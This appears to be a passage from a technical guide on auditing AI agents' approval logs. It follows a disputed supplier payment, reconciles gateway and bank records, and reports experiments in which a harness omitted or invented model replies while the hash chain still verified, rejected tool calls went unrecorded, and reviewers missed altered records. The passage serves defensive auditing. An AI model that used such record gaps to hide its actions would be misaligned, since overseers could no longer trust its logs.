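Suppose Alder's owner calls on 11 December to say that the 480 euros never arrived. Dana insists that she approved the payment to Alder. An investigator first checks the log against the accountant's last checkpoint, then follows the payment:

1. **The receipt.** The investigator computes the digest of the stored action record, rebuilds the challenge from that digest, the reference number and the nonce, and verifies the signature with Dana's public key. It is valid, so her phone signed a payment of 480 euros to the account in the record.
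2. **The execution record.** The gateway's last entry gives the bank's payment number, `P-77310`. The investigator asks the bank for its own record of that payment, since the gateway's copy could repeat the gateway's mistake. The amount and account match the receipt.
3. **The account.** The bank confirms that the money reached that account. Alder's owner produces a bank statement with a different account number.
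4. **The source of the number.** The gateway had compared the invoice with the firm's supplier list, where the two numbers agreed. The log shows that somebody changed Alder's account in that list on 2 December.

The payment system did what Dana approved, but the account number was already wrong when she saw it. An investigator who stopped at the valid receipt would have blamed Dana. Instead, the investigator now examines the change to the supplier list in the same way, starting with who requested it and whose key approved it.

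If the signature had been invalid, that would have meant the gateway paid without a proper approval. If the bank's record had shown another account, that would have meant the details changed after Dana signed. Who bears the loss is a separate legal question.

### Finding actions that nobody approved

A dispute starts with a complaint, and nobody may complain about a payment they haven't noticed. The firm can find such payments by reconciling the gateway's log with the bank's list every day:

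| Bank's record | Gateway's record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| `P-77310`: 480 euros to Alder | `approval-5521`, same account and amount | Approved |
| `P-77311`: 30 euros to a known supplier | Rule for payments below 50 euros | Allowed without approval |
| `P-77318`: 480 euros to Alder | `approval-5521`, already used | Second payment on one approval |
| `P-77325`: 950 euros to an unknown account | None | No approval found |

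The second row is why the gateway must also log which rule or standing grant allowed a payment. Otherwise, every small payment would look suspicious. The comparison should also cover approvals with no matching payment. Such an approval may simply have expired, or the bank's list may be incomplete.

Missing records make approvals harder to audit. Zhao works through an invented case in which a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. One email went out after somebody clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat, but the server that issues approvals had a complete log with no approval for that email. This alone disproves the firm's claim. Another email was sent during an hour for which the server's log had been lost, so an auditor should report that they can't tell whether anyone approved it.

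In the same case, the agent's signed and chained log listed three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway had delivered four from the account the agent shared with people. The fourth might have come from the agent or from one of those people. If the agent had not shared the account, the auditor could have ruled those people out.

Proving the firm's claim would take much more evidence than disproving it. Every email would need a matching approval, and the auditor would need a complete list of emails from a source that the agent and its operators can't alter. A signature on the agent's own log doesn't show that the log is complete, because the signature can be valid even if an email was left out.

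Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record kept by a coding agent's harness, then made the harness leave out a reply from the model in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain still verified in all 28 runs. Records can also be incomplete without any interference. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected tool calls from the model and recorded neither the calls nor the rejections.

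People and models that read only the harness's record often miss such changes. Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 records. The model that was best at telling altered records from originals flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals, while panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. The researchers then kept a separate ledger, outside the harness, of what passed between the harness and the model. In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparing the ledger with the record caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

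The second record has to cover every route the agent could use. If Dana's agent can also pay from a digital wallet, the bank's list won't include those payments, so the firm also needs the wallet provider's records.

### Privacy and retention

An approval log collects account numbers, email addresses and sometimes whole messages. The firm should limit who can read the log and store its contents encrypted and separate from the chain. Kodathala's earlier gateway computes the chain from digests and decisions, so it can later erase the encrypted contents without breaking the chain. If the contents are predictable, such as a payment between two known accounts, someone could still work them out from the digest by trying likely values. The firm can prevent this by adding a random value before computing the digest and erasing that value with the contents.

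Erasing the contents also removes most of what an investigator needs, so the firm should keep them at least until the deadline for disputing a payment has passed. If somebody later produces a copy of the original record, including the random value, the digest can still confirm that the copy is genuine.

The EU's AI Act will require automatic event logs for high-risk AI systems. According to Zhao, this starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Whether an agent is covered depends on its use. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that the act doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection for these logs, so a company that wants evidence to show outsiders must add the receipts and checkpoints itself.
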